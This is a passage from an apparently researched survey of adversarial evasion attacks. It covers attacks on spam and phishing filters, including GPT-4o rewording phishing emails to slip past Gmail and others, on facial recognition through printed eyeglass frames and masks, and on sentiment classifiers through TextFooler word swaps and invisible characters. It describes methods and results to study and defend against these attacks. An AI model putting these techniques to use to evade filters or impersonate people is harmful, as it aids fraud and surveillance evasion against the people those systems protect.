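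| The best good words found by testing the filter | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. The counts of 112 and 149 words understate how many an attacker who can't test the filter may need, because they assume the attacker chose the best source of words for each filter. The best source for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who guessed wrong would have needed 257 or 735 words.

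Without an attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But its most negative weight was nearly five times as strong as the naive Bayes filter's, so adding a well-chosen word helped a spammer evade it far more. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists an attack.

A spammer would probably lose few responses by adding nine words to a message, but might lose many by adding 845. Lowd and Meek note that adding 1,000 words makes a message much longer, but they didn't test the effect on readers.

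Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy they found. Adding good words found by testing made the naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This works only if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter look for lists of unrelated words. They expected spammers to evade this check by turning the lists into plausible text, perhaps with a language model that wrote the sentences automatically.

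### Old tricks against newer filters

Modern filters can consider word order, which should make stray good words less useful. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested this on filters built from two language models, BERT and GPT-2. They used an older type of classifier as a surrogate to find good words, then added them at various points in spam, either as a list or in complete sentences.

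Both filters were vulnerable, especially when the added text came at the start. However, they processed only 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message, so enough text at the start could push the whole offer past that limit, where a human reader would still see it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how these models would classify a message they had processed in full.

Tang and Li recognise that the spammer also has to consider the reader, who is likely to be suspicious of a jumble of unrelated words. Burying the words deep in the message makes them less visible, but the attack worked less well there. It worked best where the words were most likely to put the reader off.

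Invisible changes avoid this conflict because the reader sees exactly the original message, so an attacker would prefer them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested text-message filters against both visible and invisible changes. Three older types of model fell below 20% accuracy under every attack. A BERT filter stayed accurate under visible changes but did less well under invisible ones, and fastText fell to about 33% accuracy under invisible changes.

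*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) found that newer filters are also vulnerable to attacks built on a model similar to their own. Its most effective method used an LSTM, a type of neural network, to pick out the words that looked most like spam. Of the filters tested, the LSTM filter lost the most accuracy.

### Messages reworded by language models

A language model can rewrite the whole message, so the spammer no longer needs to add irrelevant text. Afane, Wei and colleagues tested this on widely used filters in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024). They took 600 phishing emails from a public collection and had GPT-4o reword each one twice, once from instructions alone and once with three examples to imitate. The table shows how many of the 600 each filter missed.

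| Filter | Original emails | Reworded from instructions | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |
| Naive Bayes | 33 (5.5%) | 82 (13.7%) | 182 (30.3%) |

These percentages are shares of the 600 emails. Afane and colleagues report slightly different detection rates, such as 83.0% for Gmail in the last column, but their counts add up to 600 phishing emails only if that rate is 80.5%. The attack success rate against Gmail was between 18% and 20%, depending on whether the 11 originals that Gmail missed also got through after rewording.

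It is less clear whether the emails kept their purpose. GPT-4o's instructions were to keep the topic and ask for the same information, but also to remove urgency, deadlines and sums of money. In one example, a warning that an account would be blocked within 24 hours became a polite notice that an upgrade was available. The link remained, but the threat that would have made people click it was gone. Afane and colleagues argue that a calmer tone makes readers less defensive and more likely to respond. That is plausible, but they do not report testing this on readers.

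The missing sums of money matter more in their second set, 400 emails that mostly promised large payments or asked for personal information. Gmail missed 4 of the originals and 49 of the versions reworded from instructions. A fraudulent offer that no longer mentions a large payment may not tempt anyone, like the loan advertisement without the word "mortgage". Afane and colleagues don't report how many of the 49 still made a tempting offer.

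Language models used as filters had the same weakness on this second set. GPT-4 missed 1 of the 400 originals and 35 of the emails reworded with examples, while Gemini missed 14 and 89. Training the simpler classifiers on reworded emails raised their average accuracy on such emails by 10 to 13 percentage points.

A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, produced much worse figures for Gmail. It used 63 phishing emails that GPT-4o had written from scratch. According to Teesside University, where the researchers worked, Gmail let 86% of them through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%.

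These emails had no originals for comparison, so we can't tell from the figures how much the wording helped. Mail services can also consider the sender and the links, and a new message from an account with no bad history might pass whatever it contains. Yahoo and Outlook differed so much on the same 63 emails that it is risky to generalise about "current filters" from any one service.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) measured how often people clicked the link in an email, which these experiments leave out. People clicked in 12% of ordinary control emails, 54% of phishing emails written by human experts and 54% of those produced entirely by AI. With some human help, the AI emails reached 56%. Automating the writing therefore need not reduce the attacker's response rate.

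However, the study tested whether those emails persuaded people, not whether rewording got them past a filter. Heiding's 54% can't be multiplied by the 19.5% that got past Gmail, because the two figures come from different sets of emails, and the emails that evade filters best may persuade people least. Emails that persuade people can also be easy for a model to recognise. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails in a larger collection, with no false alarms.

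A better experiment would send the same reworded messages through a filter and then to readers. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used language models to produce 23,100 variants of real emails, with labels that include what the attacker wants. These provide some of the material for an easier check, which is to compare a message's purpose before and after rewording. This would catch an email that no longer asks for the password, but not one that asks unconvincingly.

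### A phishing contest with an exact test

The 2021 phishing contest described earlier, a track of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, checked how a web page looked instead of testing readers. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), by CUJO AI, the company that set the task, gives the rules. Contestants earned a point each time one of the ten pages scored below 0.1 on one of the seven detectors, if the altered page looked exactly the same as the original in Chrome.

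Four teams scored the full 70 points. The winners used 320 queries, including the 70 needed to submit a complete solution, so they used only 250 to develop their attack. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about the detectors. The other five entrants scored between 3 and 48, and the one with 3 points used 110,222 queries.

The seven detectors were similar, which makes beating all of them less impressive. The first used every feature unmodified. Each later one limited the range of more features, so that contestants couldn't fool it with extreme values. CUJO AI had expected a good trick to work on every page, and used the detectors to make the contest progressively harder.

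The winners exploited the difference between a page's source code, which the detectors read, and the picture that a browser draws from it. They disguised the original phishing page among harmless text in the source code and left the browser to restore it, so visitors would still see the usual page.

The property test was strict about appearance. The contestant who came third had to abandon an early version because the browser displayed it slightly differently, though a victim might never have noticed. The test did not restrict the source code, which was the detectors' only input. An attacker can freely change any part of a model's input that the property test does not check, and in this contest that was almost the whole file.

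Matching appearances also doesn't prove that a phishing page still works. The page has to collect what people type into it, and a picture of a login form could look identical to the original without collecting anything. The winners' pages probably did still work, since the browser restored the original, but the published rules required only that they look the same.

For the 2022 contest, CUJO AI supplied eight detectors and trained some of them on the structure that a browser builds when it interprets a page. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), a review by one of the organisers, credits this change with stopping the older attacks. In *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (2024), Gao, Ampel and Samtani tried the 2021 method and scored 20 points out of a possible 80. It still beat two detectors on every page and came close on two more, but failed clearly against the other four. Gao and colleagues think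 the organisers had also retrained the detectors to resist the previous year's tricks, so the new way of reading pages may only partly explain the low score.

They then tried hiding harmless content in the page from visitors. By their count, 67 of the 80 scores fell below 0.1, a success rate of 84%. But four of the ten altered pages no longer looked the same as the originals, and the team finished third with 46 points, or 58%.

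Their approach could work even on detectors that read the browser's page structure, which includes hidden elements as well as visible ones. A detector that examined the rendered page as an image would ignore anything hidden, but it would have to handle tricks phishers already use, such as blurred logos and cropped images.

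## Facial recognition: the same person under another name

An attack carried out in front of a camera automatically preserves the attacker's identity, because someone who puts on strange glasses is still the same person. The attacker mainly has to avoid looking odd. An attack on a photograph may not preserve identity, because enough editing can turn a picture of one person into a picture of another.

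### From a face to a list of numbers

A facial recognition system first finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the result into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 128 or 512 of them). Training teaches the network to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person and different ones to pictures of different people. As Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) explain in *AuraMask*, most modern systems compare two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

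cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

This cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and τ is 0.5. Anna's stored embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and a new photograph of her gives (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the system recognises her. Ben's stored embedding is (−0.96, −0.28), and its similarity with the new photograph is −0.8, so the system doesn't take her for Ben.

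A phone compares one face with one stored embedding, which is called verification. Police scanning a crowd compare each face with a whole list, which is called identification.

### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging, as mentioned earlier, means avoiding recognition, and impersonation means being taken for one chosen person. If e(x′) is the embedding of the changed face, each goal gives the attacker a number to get below zero:

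- Dodging: cos(e(x′), the attacker's stored embedding) − τ
- Impersonation: τ − cos(e(x′), the target's stored embedding)

If Anna changes her photograph so that its embedding becomes (−0.28, 0.96), its similarity to her stored embedding falls to 0.35 and she has dodged recognition. Its similarity to Ben's is 0, so she hasn't impersonated him. Dodging only requires moving the embedding far enough from her stored one, in any direction, but impersonation requires moving it close to another person's.

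Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, measured the difference between dodging and impersonation in a contest to build systems that resist altered photographs. Against the winning system, one gradient method succeeded in 40.6% of dodging attempts and 19.8% of impersonations, and another succeeded in 14.0% and 6.1%. Dodging also succeeded more often against two of the other three systems. Impersonation succeeded more often against the weakest system, but that system made so many mistakes on unaltered photographs that its results are poor evidence.

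The two most successful dodging attacks on the winner were much cruder. Corrupting the most significant part of each pixel value worked 81.8% of the time, and drawing a grid of black lines over the face worked 71.1%. Both leave obvious marks, so they would be useful only if nobody inspects the picture.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) calls dodging "obfuscation", and Tremoço and colleagues call it "evasion". Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, distinguish being mistaken for someone else from matching nobody. The distinction matters to the person whose name the software wrongly returns. Their experiment tested many versions of the software, which together identified disguised white participants as one other man about 950 times.

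The property that must be preserved again depends on who else sees the face. People who alter their own photographs for privacy usually want their friends to recognise them, and they also want to look good.

### Printed eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known physical attack. The researchers had full access to three neural networks, which recognised 2,622, 143 and 10 people. When they could change any pixel of a face in a digital photograph, every attempt at dodging and impersonation on the largest network succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. A change that small could not be printed and worn, because printing and scanning a pattern alters each pixel by an average of 22.9.

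They therefore confined the changes to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and searched for colours r that minimised

Σ loss(x + r) + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r).

The first term adds up how far the network's output is from the desired answer across a set of photographs x of the wearer. A pattern that works on only one photograph gets a high total, so the search favours patterns that still work when the wearer's pose or expression changes slightly.

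Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, which look more natural and are captured more reliably by cameras. The non-printability score (NPS) is low when a printer can produce the colours. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances to every colour on a list of printable ones, so an exact match makes the product zero. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability count.

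Three of the researchers then wore printed frames, which cost about 22 cents each. The table shows the share of their pictures that achieved each goal. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold that kept false matches rare.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
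| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked nearly every time, but impersonation depended heavily on which wearer was paired with which target. A confidence threshold can only make impersonation harder, but it makes dodging easier because the system also rejects correct matches made with low confidence.

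Wearer C never dodged the smaller network with ordinary frames, so he needed larger ones. He was the only person who wore glasses in the network's training pictures, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

The conditions were favorable to the attack, with the wearers standing at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its model. They succeeded with all four pairs of people they tried, using an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair, but only with glasses drawn onto digital photographs.

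The researchers called the frames inconspicuous but did not test this on anyone, and said that a proper measurement would need human subjects. Sharif's thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks* (2019), describes a later version in which a neural network learned to generate frames that resemble real ones. They asked people which frames looked real and tried the attack in brighter light. The new frames were less conspicuous and more reliable.

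### What a camera adds

A digital test uses a fixed picture, while a camera may take dozens of a person walking past. Wearer B's glasses prevented recognition in 97.2% of frames. If frames were independent and a single match raised an alarm, B would get through 50 of them unrecognised only about 24% of the time. Repetition helps an impersonator: someone with a 16% chance per attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the system allows ten attempts and sets no threshold. Successive frames resemble one another, so the real effects would be smaller.

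Camera angle and lighting also affect how well the system recognises people without a disguise. Petrelli and colleagues had 14 people walk towards cameras at a mock access gate, in a corridor with patchy lighting, and in a hall where the camera was high in a corner. At the gate, both of the models they tested recognised everyone who wore no disguise. In the corridor, one model's recognition rate was no higher than 70%. Poor conditions can therefore make a disguise seem more effective than it is, so a dodging rate means little without the failure rate for undisguised faces.

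Petrelli and colleagues recruited 39 people for a larger test at the gate and tried 54 configurations of the software. Product designers created the disguises by intuition instead of calculating patterns to fool a model. Without disguises, the best configuration recognised 100% of white participants, 89% of brown participants and 88% of black participants. A thin fabric tube printed with lines and pulled over the face is conspicuous, but it reduced the best figures to 18%, 33% and 25%. An installed system would probably do worse, because the researchers picked the best configuration separately for each disguise.

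Masks over the nose and mouth failed in the designers' early trials, apparently because they left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) report that a system identified only 3.34% of people wearing their printed fabric mask, but at least 83.34% of people wearing the other masks they tried. Covering the mouth wasn't enough in either study, and the difference probably comes from the pattern, which Zolfi and colleagues had designed to fool the models. *Face De-Identification* (2026) adds that masks became a practical disguise because Covid-19 made them normal.

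Attacks on current commercial cameras work less reliably. In *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026), five volunteers held a phone displaying a calculated pattern near their mouths. The best version stopped a commercial camera from identifying them in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for patterns from earlier methods. The researchers built the patterns on surrogate models, without access to the camera's own model. With only five people, the 56% is a rough estimate. Anyone nearby would see the phone, so the attack suits an unattended door better than a guarded one.

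Many systems also run a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is recording a living face instead of a photograph, a screen or a mask. Petrelli and colleagues describe checks that detect blinking, examine skin texture or measure depth, sometimes with infrared light. The attacker has to get past this second model at the same time as the first. A flat photograph of the victim might match the stored embedding perfectly and still fail because it doesn't blink.

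Liveness checks don't stop every attack. *Face De-Identification* describes physical tests in which a printed three-dimensional attack got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often require special fabrication, equipment or a design made for one person. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, report a cheaper impersonation method that also fooled several detectors of fake faces. However, they tested it on faces displayed on a laptop screen and assumed that living people would give the same result.

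### Protecting one's own photographs

People can also use evasion to protect themselves. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey alter a photograph before its owner posts it, so that recognition systems can't easily connect it with other pictures of that person. Lagogiannis and colleagues report that people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but that few regularly use such tools. One reason is that the changes are visible and people dislike them. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) reports that common image transformations can weaken Fawkes's protection.

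Lagogiannis and colleagues responded by making the changes visible. Their filters imitate popular one-click Instagram filters while also changing the face's embedding. In a study of 630 people, participants found these filters significantly more acceptable than the earlier tools. The property to be preserved here is the owner's willingness to share the picture, which a limit on pixel changes doesn't measure.

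The filters are also designed to change the embedding less. Earlier tools pushed the similarity between the original and altered faces towards −1, while the filters push it towards 0, which is normally well below the threshold for a match. Biggio and Roli's attacker uses the whole permitted change to be safe, but extra changes to a portrait may make it look worse.

Published figures probably exaggerate how well many of these methods work. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how the developers of 13 methods had tested them. Most developers gave the recognition network the whole photograph or a roughly cropped face, whereas a deployed system aligns the face before cropping it. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered files through a realistic system, the dodging rate of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of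 their own attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer networks, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its protection.

Most of the damage came from alignment rather than cropping, because alignment resamples the face on a different grid of pixels and disrupts a pattern tuned to the original grid. Shifting the grid by half a pixel weakened the standard attack by up to 55.5 percentage points. Including the alignment step in the attacker's calculation recovered much of the loss, and raised protection by 24 to 58 points on a commercial system and the three newer networks. LowKey had already included this step, but later researchers mostly dropped it.

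Ten of the 13 methods also used the same four similarity thresholds, which were too low. They should have let about 1% of pairs of different people match, but on whole photographs they let through 2.3% to 5.4%. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 when it should be 0.4. An altered face with a similarity of 0.35 to the attacker's own face would wrongly count as a failed dodge, and one with a similarity of 0.35 to an impersonation target would wrongly count as a success. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

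### Pasting in the victim's face

The 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition had a face track as well as the phishing track described earlier. Contestants received photographs of ten celebrities and had to make each one pass as each of the other nine, which required 90 altered images. The system gave each image two scores from 0 to 1, one for its confidence that the image showed the target and one for "stealthiness", the image's structural similarity to the original. The table gives the totals out of 90, as Adversa AI listed them.

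| Entrant | Place | Confidence | Similarity | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Meinke | 1st | 89.9999 | 54.3 | Pasted in part of the victim's face, then refined the image |
| Zhe Zhao and team | 2nd | 89.9995 | 48.7 | Calculated changes on surrogate models |
| Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | 3rd | 89.9983 | 57.7 | Pasted in the victim's face |
| Jérôme Rony | 4th | 89.9845 | 61.1 | Calculated changes on a surrogate model |
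| Ryan Reeves | 6th | 89.0298 | 52.8 | Swapped faces, then blended the images |

The top four were less than 0.02 points apart on confidence, and Meinke spent hours on a final gain of 0.0005%. Similarity mattered much less than confidence. Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* (2022), which announced the rules, required a similarity of at least 0.5 for success and otherwise used similarity only to break ties. According to CUJO AI, the co-organiser, only confidence counted on the scoreboard.

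Adversa AI credits Rony with the highest similarity. But Bunzel and Graner (2022), in *Face Pasting Attack*, give their total as 61.2, which would put them slightly ahead of Rony. The organisers give it as 57.7.

Bunzel and Graner used about 200 queries per image to reach their final score. A minimal success, meaning a similarity of at least 0.5 and a higher confidence for the target than for any of the other nine people, took only about 7.7 queries on average. An image with the target's face pasted into it does show the target, so a model that identifies the target may not be making a mistake, which makes the low number less alarming.

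The similarity score couldn't detect this problem because it measures whether two images have similar structure, not whether they show the same person. Suppose the score is averaged over the whole photograph and the face fills a quarter of it. Replacing the face might lower the score to 0.2 in that quarter while the background stays at 1.0. The average is then 0.8, which comfortably passes, although the picture now shows somebody else. A new photograph of the original person in a different room could easily fail.

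Bunzel and Graner saw both kinds of error. Some of their pasted images had similarity scores near 1.0 though they looked clearly different from the originals, and they suspect that the score covered only part of the picture. When they used an image generator to try to blend two faces smoothly, the score never rose above 0.5, partly because the generator also changed the background.

Rony's entry is better evidence that the system itself was vulnerable. According to Adversa AI, he was the only entrant who didn't try to combine two images. He didn't know exactly how the system would crop each face, so he looked for changes that worked on average across many crops. Bunzel and Graner also tried an attack built on a surrogate, but without this averaging, and its mean confidence was only 0.0037.

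Even Rony's similarity total, an average of 0.68 per image, doesn't mean that people would still recognise the original celebrity. The organisers could have shown each altered image to a few people alongside ordinary photographs of all ten celebrities, and accepted the image only if those people picked the original person. Each entry had 90 images, so checking the leading entries would have taken a modest amount of work.

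## Sentiment classifiers: the same meaning in other words

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive or negative. Researchers usually test attacks on it with film and product reviews. Suppose a shop's website automatically hides negative reviews, and a customer wants their complaint to appear. The model is the site's classifier, the starting sample is the complaint, the desired output is "positive", and the preserved property is that other shoppers still understand the same complaint.

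This property is harder to protect than a face's identity, because the true sentiment of a review depends entirely on its words, which are exactly what the attacker changes. If O(x) is again the label that people give to x, the attack has to achieve

f(x′) = t and O(x′) = O(x),

and every new word could alter O as well as f. If a substitution weakens praise so much that readers no longer see it as praise, the model is right to change its answer, and the attacker has only written a different review.

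This customer also needs to preserve the complaint's meaning, not just its sentiment. If a complaint about a broken zip becomes one about slow delivery, it is still negative, but readers no longer learn about the zip. Some of the experiments below check only whether the sentiment survived, while others check the whole meaning.

### One review, two substitutions

A toy classifier adds up word weights and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. It gives "gripping" a weight of 1.0, "slow" −0.7 and every other word in the review zero. An attacker who wants the label "negative" tries two substitutes for "gripping", each with a weight of 0.4.

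| Review | Score | Model's label | What readers would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is slow but gripping | 0.3 | Positive | Positive |
| The film is slow but engrossing | −0.3 | Negative | Positive |
| The film is slow but watchable | −0.3 | Negative | Lukewarm at best |

Replacing "gripping" with "engrossing" is a valid attack because the words mean nearly the same thing, but the model gives "engrossing" too little weight, perhaps because it rarely appeared in the training reviews. "Watchable" deserves its low weight because it is fainter praise. Both substitutions change one word and produce the same score, and an attack success rate would count both.

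### How TextFooler chooses its words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe TextFooler, probably the best-known attack that swaps words. It needs the model's scores but not its weights, and it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the current label falls. If the deletion flips the label, add the rise in the other label's probability. Rank the words by the result, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "when".
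2. Take the top-ranked word and list up to 50 words with similar embeddings, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard any substitute that is a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the text, compare the sentence embeddings before and after, and discard those with too low a similarity.
4. Submit the remaining versions to the model. If any of them flips the label, choose the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that most lowers the original label's probability, and move on to the next word.

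Suppose the model gives the original review in the toy example a 57% probability of being positive. Deleting "gripping" lowers the positive probability to 33% and raises the negative probability from 43% to 67%, so the word's importance is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. Deleting "slow" raises the positive probability to 73%, which gives an importance of −0.16. TextFooler would therefore start with "gripping".

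Word embeddings work like face embeddings, but ordinary ones place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "good" can end up near "bad". TextFooler therefore uses embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms farther apart.

The table shows how much TextFooler reduced the accuracy of three models, including BERT, which was among the best available in 2019.

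| Reviews | Average length | Convolutional network | LSTM | BERT | Words changed to fool BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single sentences about films) | 20 words | 78.0% to 2.8% | 80.7% to 3.1% | 86.0% to 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 215 words | 89.2% to 0.0% | 89.8% to 0.3% | 90.9% to 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 152 words | 93.8% to 1.1% | 96.0% to 2.1% | 97.0% to 6.6% | 13.9% |

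The attack depended heavily on the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence filter made less difference, lowering accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2%.

The paper's prose describes a filter that compares the altered text with the original, but its pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one. Under the pseudocode's rule, a text could drift far from the original through a series of small steps.

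Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers check 100 altered MR sentences. The labels people gave to the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91, counting "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. Their transfer test gives some indirect evidence that the substitutions preserved the sentiment. The convolutional network still correctly labelled 84.1% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, and substitutions that reversed the sentiment should have changed its answer more often.

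### Setting the limits by human judgement

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, looked more closely at TextFooler's output and found many changes like "watchable". In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. In another, it replaced "hardly memorable" with "just memorable", and the label changed from negative to positive. Most people would probably agree with BERT's new label in the first case, and some would in the second.

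To measure the problem, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, then collected ten ratings of each example from online workers. The workers saw both versions and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". An older attack that used a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

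These ratings look much worse than Jin's 0.91, partly because the raters were asked a different question. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. "The film is slow but gripping" and "The film is slow but tedious" are similar in this sense.

They then looked for similarity limits at which people would, on average, agree that the meaning had not changed. They chose 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT with its original limits and with the new ones.

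| Reviews | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, new limits | Success, original limits | Success, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Some attacks that met the new limits clearly preserved the meaning of the text. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's classification from negative to positive.

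A strict cut-off also rejects good synonyms that fall below it, so the drop doesn't mean that all the other successes were invalid. Human writers did better in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). They replaced words by hand and succeeded 49% of the time, even though they had to try to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. That experiment differed in other ways, but it suggests that TextFooler's new limits excluded many valid attacks.

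Morris and colleagues also removed the new limits one at a time. Without the word limit, the attack's success rate rose to 52.9% on MR, 74.6% on Yelp and 87.1% on IMDB, even though every altered text had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 to the original. The effect grew with the length of the reviews. This is consistent with a few changed words hardly moving the embedding of a long text, and it makes whole-text similarity a weak test for long reviews. Removing the grammar checker barely changed the success rate.

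Attacks had also been hard to compare because they worked under different limits. TextFooler had seemed to search better than the genetic algorithm, but under the same limits the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often on MR, at 12.0% against 10.6%. The genetic algorithm needed about 4,432 queries per review, compared with TextFooler's 27.

### Do readers still see the same sentiment?

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 adults for a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, in which people labelled altered reviews without seeing the original versions. They tested nine word-swapping attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled the sentiment of each, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered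 it. The table shows some of the results.

| Text | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

People disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of the altered reviews, but also on 11% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

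Human labels for text altered by BAE and CLARE were only slightly better than chance. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence but need not be synonyms of the originals, so they can easily reverse the sentiment. For example, "gripping" and "dull" are both grammatical in "The film is slow but ...".

On this test, TextFooler's reviews did not differ significantly from unaltered ones. This is consistent with its poor ratings from Morris's workers, because a review can stay positive while its meaning changes. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people both versions and asked about the meaning, TextFooler averaged only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. Its changes would often be good enough for a customer who only needs shoppers to see that a review is negative, but they are riskier for one who wants to warn shoppers about a particular fault.

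The number of changed words was not significantly related to whether people still gave a text its original label. However, texts with more changed words looked more suspicious and their meaning was less clear. Limiting the number of substitutions may therefore help an attack go unnoticed, but it doesn't help preserve the sentiment.

The exact percentages depend on the sample, which Dyrmishi and colleagues chose to cover different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. People may also notice less in longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers of research papers struggled to find the paragraph containing synonym changes even when they knew the paper had been altered.

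### Changes that don't show on the screen

An attacker can avoid most of these questions by leaving the displayed text unchanged. Computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on a screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes look-alike letters, invisible characters, and control characters that make text appear in a different order from its stored order.

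These changes disrupt the step in which a model divides text into words or parts of words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which tests an attack of this kind by Boucher and colleagues, explains that the new characters aren't in the model's vocabulary, so the model treats the word as unknown or splits it in the wrong places. If the toy classifier no longer recognises "gripping", the word's weight drops to zero and the score falls to −0.7, although readers still see the original praise.

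The property preserved here is the text's appearance. This also preserves the meaning for someone reading the screen, so the attacker needs no synonyms or human ratings. The meaning may be lost for a blind person whose software reads the stored characters aloud. Some look-alike characters also don't closely resemble the ones they replace, and *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models recognise many of those that do.

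These changes add nothing to the message, so a defender can often undo them without affecting it. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters got 41% of samples past a detector of AI-written text, but only 2% after the researchers mapped the letters back to ordinary ones. Word swaps hardly worked on the same detector because the search found no substitution worth making in 49 of 50 samples.

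Readers can usually correct ordinary misspellings, but a misspelling preserves the meaning only if the correction is obvious. Changing one letter of "I would not buy this again" can produce "I would now buy this again", which reverses the sentiment without looking like a mistake.

### Language models as classifiers

Recent language models can classify a review from a written instruction, without training on labelled reviews, and they seem to resist simple word swaps better than BERT did. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that takes an instruction and a set of options and returns a choice instead of text. On 50 short film-review texts, each in two answer formats, Jev initially got 98 of the 100 cases right.

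They also had two other language models label each altered text, without giving them the original label. An attack passed this check only if both models chose the original label. The last column of the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

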